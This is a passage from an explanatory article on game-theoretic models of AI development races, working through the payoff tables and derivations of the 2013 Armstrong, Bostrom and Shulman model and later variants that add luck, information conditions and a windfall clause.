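# Formal models of AI development races and the research that followed them

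## What a formal model of an AI race is

A formal model of an AI race is a simplified mathematical description of several developers (firms, research teams or states) that compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by taking less care. The modeler specifies each developer's options and goals and how its choices affect the chance of a catastrophe, then works out what self-interested developers would choose. Researchers have built such models since 2013, nearly always to find out when competition leads developers to give up safety for speed, even if no developer wants the catastrophe that may follow.

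Formal models of AI races use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The players in the game are the AI developers. Each player chooses from a set of actions and gets a payoff, a number that expresses how good the outcome is for that player. The payoff can represent profit, national security or survival.

### Careful or fast: an example with two developers

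Suppose that developers A and B each choose once between being careful and being fast, and that neither sees the other's choice in advance.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical critique of the view that states should race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task). The two actions in the paper are "not racing" and "racing".

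If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Being fast is better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because both end up being fast and getting 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

The outcome in which both are fast is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Players can also reach one gradually, without calculating it in advance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest of the AI race models, describes how each team cuts its safety a little, then a little more in response to the others' cuts, until no team would gain by cutting further.

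If both developers are careful, as in the top left of the table, and A switches to fast, A gains 1 and B loses 3. Economists call B's loss an externality, meaning a loss that falls on someone other than the decider, who therefore has no reason to count it. A makes the switch even though the two developers' combined payoff falls from 6 to 4.

The game changes if being fast against a careful rival brings only 2, perhaps because the danger of haste offsets much of the value of the prize. A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 rather than 2), but still does better by being fast if B is fast (2 rather than 0). There are two Nash equilibria, one with both careful and one with both fast, and both developers prefer the careful one. This is a coordination game called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if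 he doubts that the other will turn up.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer will break a promise to be careful unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for breaking it. In the coordination game, each developer will keep the promise if it is confident that the other will, so the difficulty is establishing that confidence. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his competitors were sure to join it, and he answered "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Someone who means this answer literally has the payoffs of the coordination game, but someone who merely prefers a world in which everybody pauses could be in either game.

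Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise two payoffs in their table. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because they think racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, and they lower the payoff to racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first developer could dominate the rest. Racing and holding back then have equal payoffs against a rival that holds back, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so the revised table is exactly on the border between the two games.

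Some simple algebra shows what can push a race across that border. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, models two sides that can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If one side wins and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, both sides lose D. If neither side builds, both get 0.

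- A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This beats 0 only if p is smaller than W/(W + D).
- A side that pauses while the other builds can expect −(1 − p)W − pD. If it builds too, it has even odds of winning or losing, the W terms cancel, and −pD remains. So building is always the better reply to a builder, short of certain disaster.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if the two are equal in size, it is 50 percent. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that someone who expects to shape the whole future by winning might consider winning at least as good as disaster is bad, which would move the threshold to 50 percent or higher. People disagree about which game real developers are in, and the algebra shows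 only that the answer depends on the probability of disaster and on how bad disaster is relative to how good winning is.

### What most of the models have in common

Most AI race models derive the numbers in their payoff tables from three assumptions: the first developer to finish gets a reward, safety precautions slow development, and danger rises as safety falls.

The reward varies between models. In the 2013 model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and less if a rival does, with the reduction depending on how hostile the teams are to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives developers a modest benefit in every round of work and a far bigger prize for completing the last round first. Other models have no finish line. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profit at each moment rises with its own capability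 and falls with its rival's, so the firm benefits from a lead for as long as it holds one.

The model must also make safety slow a developer down, or nobody would be tempted to drop it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. Han and colleagues give a developer that skips precautions a higher speed. If it moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful developer, it finishes in about 67 rounds a race that would take the careful developer 100, and it also saves the cost of the precautions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), speed and safety draw on the same scarce resources, so a firm that puts more into one has less for the other.

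In the 2013 model, the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In Han and colleagues' model, the chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer ignored safety. Models that follow a race through time usually use a hazard rate, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and implies a disaster probability of about 11 percent (1 − e^−0.12).

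Modellers also have to specify what the developers know and when they can act. In a static model, each developer chooses once and cannot react to its rivals. In a dynamic model, it can watch them and speed up, slow down or stop. Armstrong and colleagues use a static model and solve it for three cases: developers know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

### On whom the disaster falls

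"Disaster" means quite different things in different models. In the 2013 model, every team gets a payoff of 0 if a disaster occurs, whichever team caused it. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise assume that a disaster affects all the competitors. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

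In Han and colleagues' main model, a developer that ignores safety risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has earned but leave its rivals unharmed. They also analyze versions in which the setback spreads to the others, and report that their main results still hold. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment that puts language models into a race of this type, follows the main model. An unlucky draw wipes out the careless company's whole payoff, including the prize, and leaves the other companies' payoffs unchanged.

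Suppose two developers each have 10 at stake, and developer A's haste adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If the disaster is private, A's expected loss rises by 1 and its rival's doesn't change. If the disaster is shared, each developer's expected loss rises by 1, for a total of 2, but A still counts only its own. Gan calls the danger that a developer's speed creates for others the hazard externality, and it grows with the number of developers at risk. Developers can also be reckless when disaster is private, but then they risk their own stake and hurt their rivals only by taking customers and the prize from them.

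Most of these games give the public no payoff, so even a shared disaster is usually shared only among the developers. Gan's benchmark of coordinated development, for example, leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and they remark in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that firms that also cared about harm to society would find restraint easier. A level of risk that developers in a model jointly accept is therefore not necessarily one that anyone else should accept.

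### Patent races and contests

Economists were modelling races long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), a number of identical firms each spend money on research. Each firm finishes at a random date, which tends to be earlier the more it spends, and the first to finish wins the prize. If a firm that spends x has an expected success rate of h(x), its chance of finishing first is its own h(x) divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. A firm with twice the rate of its only rival therefore has a two-in-three chance of winning. Dasgupta and Stiglitz published a similar model in 1980.

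*Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers's 1985 doctoral thesis, calls such competitions tournaments because they have winners and losers. It finds that these early models capture the racing itself poorly, because each firm sets its research effort once, at the start, and can never respond to a rival. Vickers and Christopher Harris built models in which firms move in sequence. In these models, a firm that gets far enough ahead makes its rival give up. The lead it needs depends on the distance to the finish, how much each firm values the prize, and how efficient each firm is. In another version, where progress from stage to stage is uncertain, the firms compete hardest when they are close together. Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper, which recent papers on AI race models cite as a predecessor, is part of this work.

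The theory of contests, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, also assumes that effort raises the chance of winning a prize, but the prize need not be a patent. Its central tool is the contest success function, a formula that calculates each contestant's chance of winning from everyone's efforts. The formula can include a measure of decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead results in victory. The contest is close to a lottery when decisiveness is low, and any lead is enough to win when it is infinite. Emery and colleagues point out that the 2013 AI model is the infinite case.

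Externalities were already present in the older races. Each of Loury's firms ignores the harm that its research does to its rivals' chances, and so spends more than would be best for society. But the worst that can happen to a loser is that it has wasted its money. AI race models added a disaster that can destroy the losers together with the winner, and Fudenberg and Koh single out this common hazard as what separates their work from patent races. A firm that lags in a patent race has to fear only the leader's success. A developer that lags in an AI race has to fear the leader's failure as well, which gives the two a common interest that patent racers lack. (Models with a private disaster stay closer to the older type.)

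### What a model can establish

A model can show that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions, and which of those assumptions it needs. In the 2013 model, developers who know each other's capabilities are more dangerous than developers who know only their own. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when decisiveness is high. An argument in prose would probably not have revealed that condition, because such arguments rarely specify how much a small lead is worth.

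The algebra in a model cannot show whether its assumptions are true. Armstrong and colleagues write that they "simply assume" a definite probability of disaster that rises as precautions fall. Han and colleagues turned to modelling because data on the AI race were hard to get, so their results cannot substitute for that data. Gan presents the baseline numbers as a scenario and warns that they are not estimates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs in their tables, not their size. The order is enough to distinguish one game from another, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is.

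### The main models from 2013 to 2026

- **2013:** Armstrong and colleagues, a static race among any number of teams (journal version 2016).
- **2019:** Han and colleagues, a race over many rounds in a population of developers that imitate one another's successful behaviour.
- **2020:** *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which extend the race of 2019; also Naudé and Dimitri, on taxes and public procurement.
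- **2021:** *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2013 model to study a pledge to share extreme profits.
- **2022:** Emery and colleagues, the 2013 model with chance in who wins (journal version 2024); also Stafford and colleagues, a dynamic race in which waiting allows developers to learn.
- **2023:** Jensen and colleagues, on the price of computing power and subsidies for safety.
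- **2026:** Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, on market structure; Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, on the United States and China; Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin*, on firms that can stop for good; Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, on firms that can slow down and resume; and Gan, on labs that choose how much computing power to put into research.

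## The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, issued the earliest of these models as an eight-page technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* printed it in 2016. Later papers often repeat its surprising claim that the danger grows as competitors know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The model's formulas support only part of that claim. The derivations require only basic probability and a little calculus.

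### The set-up

A number n of developers compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely and no connection between one developer's number and another's. Each then picks its safety level s, from 0 to 1. The highest score, c − s, wins, and the winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster. The payoffs are:

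- 1 for a developer whose own AI works,
- 1 − e for a developer when a rival's AI works,
- 0 for everybody if there is a disaster.

The number e measures enmity between developers. At e = 0, a developer doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The other parameter, μ, measures capability in units of safety, since each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one. A developer that goes from total safety to none therefore adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.4, that is two and a half times the largest possible gap in capability, so a developer that neglects safety can beat a far more capable one. If μ is 6, reducing safety rarely makes up for a lack of capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore call μ the importance of capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets it as the average difficulty of building the AI relative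 to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

In one of the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues solve, developers don't know their own capability. The researchers explain that AI groups knew well enough what people and resources they had, but didn't know how hard AI was or which route would lead to it, so they had little idea how capable they were.

### When developers know nothing

Developers that all lack the same information have no reason to behave differently, so the equilibrium to look for is one in which they all choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

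The developer gains in races that it would have lost by less than ε and now wins. This happens with probability ε/μ, however many rivals there are, because the developer's own capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length μ. In those races, the developer gets s instead of (1 − e)s, a gain of es, so the expected gain is εes/μ.

The team would have won a fraction 1/n of the races anyway, and in those races the probability that its AI works is now lower by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n.

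At an equilibrium, the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and developers choose total safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

For two developers with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the formula gives s = 0.4 and a disaster probability of 0.60. A developer that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/0.4, or 0.025. Winning in place of the rival is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the expected gain is 0.005. The expected loss from the added disaster risk is 0.01 times the developer's original one-half chance of winning, also 0.005.

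With five developers, s falls to 0.16 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.84. Relative to s, a small edge over the field helps in as many races as before, but each developer now wins only one race in five, so it has less reason to worry about the quality of its own AI.

This recklessness doesn't affect who wins. Everyone gives up the same amount of safety, so the most capable developer comes first, just as it would if everyone were perfectly safe. The most capable developer also wins under the other two information conditions. But the race lowers the value of the result. Averaged over winning and losing, each of the two developers in the example would get 0.75 if both chose total safety, but gets only 0.30 in equilibrium.

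### When each developer knows only its own capability

A developer can now adjust its safety to its capability, so the solution is a rule s(x) that gives a safety level for each capability x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the score x − s(x) rises with x. If it fell, they argue, a developer could do better by destroying some of its own capability. The most capable developer therefore wins, so a developer with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

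Again let a developer trim its safety by ε. It now overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable than itself. How many it overtakes depends on how tightly scores bunch together, and so on the slope of the rule, written s′. If safety rises almost as fast as capability, scores are nearly level and a small cut jumps past a lot of rivals. The chance of winning rises by

ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹].

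Each extra win is worth es, as before. The cost is ε times the chance that the developer would have won anyway, (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling leaves

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′).

A straight line through zero, s = ax, solves this if e(n − 1)a = 1 − a. So

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to the point where x reaches en − e + 1, and total safety above it.

For the two developers in the example, the divisor is 1.5. A developer with capability 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with 0.15 chooses 0.1. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 0.4 averages 0.267, so the winner's safety averages 0.178 and the probability of disaster is 0.82. With five developers, the winner is more capable on average (0.333), but the divisor is 3, so the winner's safety averages 0.111 and the probability of disaster is 0.89.

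The probability of disaster is 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ is below en − e + 1. Above that, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ], which shrinks quickly as μ grows but never reaches zero, because there is always some chance that every developer is weak and the winner has therefore taken few precautions.

These two derivations cover only small changes in safety, but a developer doesn't gain from a large change either. With private information, for instance, a developer with capability x that behaves as if it had capability y does better as y approaches x from either side, and best when the two are equal.

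### When everyone knows everything

With public information, only the leader and the runner-up matter, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities. Because the developers can work out exactly who will win, small changes in safety no longer produce small changes in the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore switch to a different argument and ask at what point the runner-up would rather lose.

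If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning would therefore bring it at most s − Δ, while losing brings it (1 − e)s. The two are equal when es = Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if Δ is larger than e. Any higher, and the runner-up would undercut it.

Suppose that e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the runner-up chooses 0.1. Their scores tie, and the model gives the tie to the leader. The runner-up gets half of 0.2, or 0.1, by losing. If it lowered its safety level slightly to win, it would get slightly less than 0.1, so it keeps its level at 0.1.

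The leader's margin over the second developer averages μ/(n + 1), so for μ below e the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)]. For μ of e or more, the probability is higher by (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ], because any margin beyond e adds no safety. In the example, the probability is 0.73 with two developers and 0.87 with five.

There are also less safe equilibria, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman don't mention. Suppose that, with the same gap of 0.1, the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0 and the leader chooses 0.1. The scores tie and the leader wins. The leader can't be any safer without losing the race. The runner-up has no reason to be safer, because nobody will switch on its AI and its payoff doesn't depend on its own safety. So this is a Nash equilibrium too, and so is everything between it and the safer one. If developers always ended up in the worst of these equilibria, the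 two-developer risk would be 0.87 rather than 0.73, and public information would be more dangerous than private.

There are good grounds for Armstrong and colleagues' choice of the safer equilibrium, though. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the journal version of the 2022 paper that added chance to the race, shows that there is only one equilibrium if luck plays any part in who wins. As the amount of luck approaches zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the runner-up's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e, the same values as in the safer equilibrium.

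### The probabilities side by side

Here are the disaster probabilities from the three sets of formulas, at half and full enmity and at low and high importance of capability.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Developers | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.081 |
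| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.335 |

As one would guess, risk falls steeply as capability becomes more important and rises with enmity. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, which depends on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks gains little. They think enmity is easier to influence. Developers could share discoveries, merge projects or agree on common aims, and with enough trust they could agree to leave the Nash equilibrium.

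Adding developers usually increases the danger, but it can also reduce it. With private information, e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two developers to five cuts the risk from 0.021 to 0.005. Under private information, only developers whose capability is below a threshold take risks, so the winner takes risks only if every developer is below it. With two developers, the threshold is 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 6, and the chance that both are below it is 1 in 16. With five, the threshold rises to 3, but the chance that all five are below it is only 1 in 32. Even when all five are below it, the winner is likely to be proportionally closer to the threshold than the winner of two would be, and therefore safer.

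At this level of enmity, the effect reverses at a μ of about 3.8, below which five developers are more dangerous than two. At full enmity, the crossover is at about 7.3, so the bottom rows of the table don't show it. If the developers at μ = 6 and half enmity also know each other's capabilities, adding three competitors more than doubles the risk, from 0.081 to 0.187. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers. They say splitting developers up would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure that the separated groups didn't remember each other's capabilities. One reader of *AI arms race*, a forum post about the paper, concluded from this reasoning that we should hope for a monopoly.

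### Does more information raise the danger?

The claim about information combines three comparisons, two of which hold for any number of developers and any positive enmity. Developers that know nothing about capabilities are safer than developers that know only their own, and also safer than developers that know everyone's.

The claim fails when private information is compared with public information. If μ is below e, no developer is ever capable enough to choose total safety, and the winner's average safety is μ/[e(n + 1)] with public information and μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] with private information. The first is larger if en − e + 1 is greater than en, which simplifies to e being less than 1. So whenever μ is below e and enmity is less than total, letting developers see each other's capabilities makes the race safer than letting each see only its own, regardless of the number of developers.

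When e = 1 and μ is below 1, both probabilities equal 1 − μ/(n + 1), as in the fifth and sixth rows of the table. Armstrong and colleagues write that private information is safer than public at maximal enmity, but that is true only for μ above 1.

The region in which public information is safer is also sizable. With two developers, it extends to a μ of about 1.67 when e is 0.5, and to about 1.44 even when e is 0.9. With five developers and an e of 0.5, it extends to about 1.94.

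The claim is right for large μ, and Armstrong and colleagues explain why. With private information, disaster requires a weak winner, so all n developers must be weak, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/μⁿ. With public information, disaster only requires the runner-up to be close behind, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/μ. For two developers with e = 0.5, doubling μ from 6 to 12 cuts the risk to a quarter with private information but only to about half with public information.

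Apart from its statement about maximal enmity, the body of the 2013 paper is consistent with all this. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman state there that public information can be safer when μ and e are low. They conclude that developers should share more in such situations and keep their knowledge to themselves when capability or enmity is higher, but warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The abstract and the conclusion, however, omit the exception for low μ and e. The abstract of the 2016 version also repeats the claim without it, though Armstrong and colleagues add there that the results would have to persist in more realistic models.

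Later papers differ in how much of the condition they keep. Emery-Xu and colleagues tie the result to high enmity, while the windfall paper says only that more knowledge can raise the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic case for a moratorium on superintelligence, credits the 2013 model with showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, and mentions no condition.

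The exception is most pronounced when enmity is very low. For two developers who barely mind who wins (e = 0.01, μ = 0.4), the probability of disaster is zero if neither knows any capabilities, about 0.025 if both know each other's capabilities and their own, and 0.74 if each knows only its own.

Two developers that are nearly indifferent to winning can still run a risk like that because their safety levels are almost equal to their capabilities, which puts all their scores very close to zero. A developer with capability 0.3 that raised its safety from just under 0.3 to 0.31 would fall behind every possible rival, including one with a capability of 0.05 and hardly any precautions. It hardly cares about winning for its own sake, but it wants to stop a more reckless developer from winning, and the only way to do that is to win. With public information, the weaker developer knows that it is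 behind and has almost nothing to gain by trying to catch up, so the stronger one can be more careful.

I would not put much weight on the 0.74 figure, because it depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to include luck in the outcome, they find that developers without enmity choose total safety under private information. The original claim also depends on much the same rule. Either way, the model gives no general reason to keep developers uninformed about each other.

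### What the model assumes

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves a lot out, and they list several refinements in a footnote.

In the model, each developer chooses its safety level once, at the same time as its rivals, and keeps it until one of them wins. A reader of *AI arms race* objected that precautions may change radically over time, and that a lab may tighten them a great deal if its leaders come to believe that their work could be catastrophic. The reader thought that this weakens the result about developers knowing their own capability, but that the result about knowing other developers' capabilities is a separate matter. A developer in the model can use knowledge of its own capability only to position itself in the race, while a real one might learn that it was close to something dangerous and slow down.

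Because the model has only one choice, it also has only one moment of danger, when the winner switches on its AI. Nothing a developer builds before then does harm or earns money. Another reader of the post pointed out that large technology companies already had good reason to stay ahead at every stage, since the best AI so far is worth a lot. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, where firms can slow down and resume, a technology that has advanced beyond its safety measures remains dangerous even during a pause.

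In the model, every developer has the same enmity towards every other. This simplifies the algebra but is plainly false of states. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that the United States would presumably have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain rather than Germany.

The cap on enmity at 1 needs more care, because it is easy to misread. Roussel and colleagues present it as an advance of their own model that the cost of catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning. One might suppose that the 2013 model, in which winning is worth 1 and disaster 0, can't represent this. But only the relative distances between payoffs affect what a developer chooses. Suppose that winning is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs C. Shift and rescale these numbers so that disaster is worth 0 and winning 1, and they become the 2013 payoffs with

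e = W/(1 + C).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a rival's success is worth nothing (W = 1), then e = 0.1. The 2013 model can therefore represent a disaster of any severity. The cap on e excludes only developers that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, a case Armstrong and colleagues set aside as beyond the paper's scope. The real difference in Roussel and colleagues' model is that states can only race or pause.

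The conversion also complicates the information claim, because low enmity can describe bitter rivals that think a disaster would be much worse than losing, as well as friendly developers. At e = 0.1 and μ = 0.4, two such rivals run no risk with no information, a risk of 0.76 with private information and a risk of 0.23 with public information. At this μ, the advantage of public information over private grows as developers take the catastrophe more seriously.

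In the model, only the winner's safety matters, so a reckless loser does no harm even if it was a day from finishing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax this assumption, since real races tend to involve many tests along the way, each with its own risk. They find that danger rises as the loser's precautions matter more.

In the model, every unit of safety slows a developer by the same amount, and no precaution ever helps it build a better product. In the discussion of *AI arms race*, one reader doubted this, arguing that a system in which useless or malicious programs can thrive isn't much use to its owner, so developers need some safety to get things working. If so, the first increases in s would not slow a developer and might even help it, and safety at low μ would stop falling before it reached zero. Developers in the model also know exactly how dangerous their AI is, because s is the probability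 that it works. The model therefore doesn't cover a developer that thinks it has chosen 0.9 but has really chosen 0.6.

In a disaster, every developer gets 0. The windfall paper observes that this doesn't have to mean extinction, since an accident that led governments to ban the technology outright would also leave every developer with nothing. The equations also contain nothing specific to AI. A reader of the forum post objected to this, suggesting that bioengineering or a superweapon would fit just as well. Someone defending the model replied that AI fits it more naturally than most technologies, because success would bring enormous benefits and failure would be equally drastic, whereas coming second in a nuclear arms race is "not so bad". The 2013 paper had already offered the model for other technological races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

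## Later static models that change what developers know and how much they mind losing

Several later papers keep the 2013 model's single choice but change one or two other parts. Some add luck, some make developers share the prize, and some make safety less of a disadvantage in the race. Their results sometimes reverse the earlier ones, and the reversal can usually be traced to one assumption.

### Adding luck to the race

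Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as advanced AI or an engineered pathogen. A disaster harms both states equally. Capabilities, safety levels and payoffs are the same as in the 2013 model with two developers, but the higher score no longer wins for certain. A developer with score k₁ beats a rival with score k₂ with probability

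1/(1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, and it is infinite in the 2013 model. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low for a novel technology, where researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high for an improved version of an existing one.

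This uncertainty is separate from ignorance about capabilities, which still depends on the same three information conditions. Even a developer that knows everyone's capability can now lose through bad luck.

Luck matters most when two developers know that they are equally capable. In the 2013 model, neither can afford any precautions, and disaster is certain. With luck, a developer that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by only about mε/4. Winning in place of the rival is worth es, so the expected gain is mεes/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the developer would have won half the time anyway. Setting the two equal gives

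s = 2/(em).

If enmity is 0.5 and m is 10, both developers choose a safety level of 0.4, and if m is 4 or less, they choose total safety.

The same thing happens, less abruptly, when developers know nothing about capabilities. For e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4, the 2013 model gives a disaster probability of 0.60. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives 0.57 at m = 50, 0.40 at m = 10 and zero once m is below about 4.5. They prove that when developers have no information or only private information, risk rises with decisiveness wherever the risk is above zero. For public information, they prove only that a fully decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

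### When revealing capabilities lowers the risk

Developers that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart. The one behind then has little to gain from rushing, and the leader can take more care. If they discover instead that they are close, both cut their precautions. Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how dangerous the close races are, and therefore on m.

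In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. The switch comes from close races. When capabilities are public, lowering m from 10 to 5 gives luck a larger role and doubles the safety level of two equally capable developers from 0.22 to 0.44. A developer that knows only its own capability usually expects a sizable gap between itself and its rival, so a little more luck barely changes its odds and it adjusts its precautions less. Having no information is at least as safe as having private information at every value of m.

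The advantage of private information doesn't keep growing as luck disappears. In the limit of no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 0.495 in this example under both conditions. Removing luck makes close races riskier but lets a clear leader be more careful, because it no longer needs a margin against a lucky rival. With a gap of 0.5, the leader's safety is about 0.50 at m = 20 and 0.56 in the limit.

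For larger μ, public information remains more dangerous even in the limit. The threshold is ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e) for enmity up to about 0.62, which gives a μ of 1.67 at e = 0.5. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube in place of the first square. That would make the threshold 2.42 and contradicts their own limiting formulas, so it is probably a misprint.)

The 2013 warning about public information therefore requires a decisive race as well as a large enough μ, because it rests on the assumption that the best performer is certain to win. In their summary, *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that real behaviour also counts against the warning, since leading AI labs published results about their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety. This is weak evidence for the newer model, however, because the 2013 formulas also predict careful developers if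 μ is large or enmity is low.

Their historical cases are only suggestive. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the American total was over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a developer taking risks because it wrongly believes it is behind. They contrast it with the public launch of Sputnik, which showed close rivals where they stood and set off a race, and with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race. But the danger in the missile case was a larger arsenal, not careless development, and South Africa's rivals could hardly race against a programme whose progress they didn't know.

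The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one quickly. If m rises this way during a race, the model implies that openness is better early and secrecy is better late. This would be hard to do because developers can't forget what they have learned about each other. In a model where developers can react to each other over time, Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain.

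When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, the risk in the no-information example with e = 0.5, μ = 0.4 and no luck rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Each developer takes less care because its care now partly protects a success that may be its rival's. They also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. A state that fears disaster takes less care against a reckless rival than against a cautious one. They identify the cautious states with democracies, based on research about military casualties, a rather different subject from laboratory safety.

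### Sharing the winner's gains

Armstrong and colleagues thought enmity was the easiest parameter to influence, and a contract might lower it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed distributing the benefits of AI more fairly through a windfall clause, a promise by AI firms to give away much of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the 2013 game and finds that it also makes developers more careful.

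Suppose that the winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes. Developers value each donated unit at 1 − d, where d is 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI works, the payoffs are:

- (1 − τ) + τ(1 − d), or 1 − τd, for the winner,
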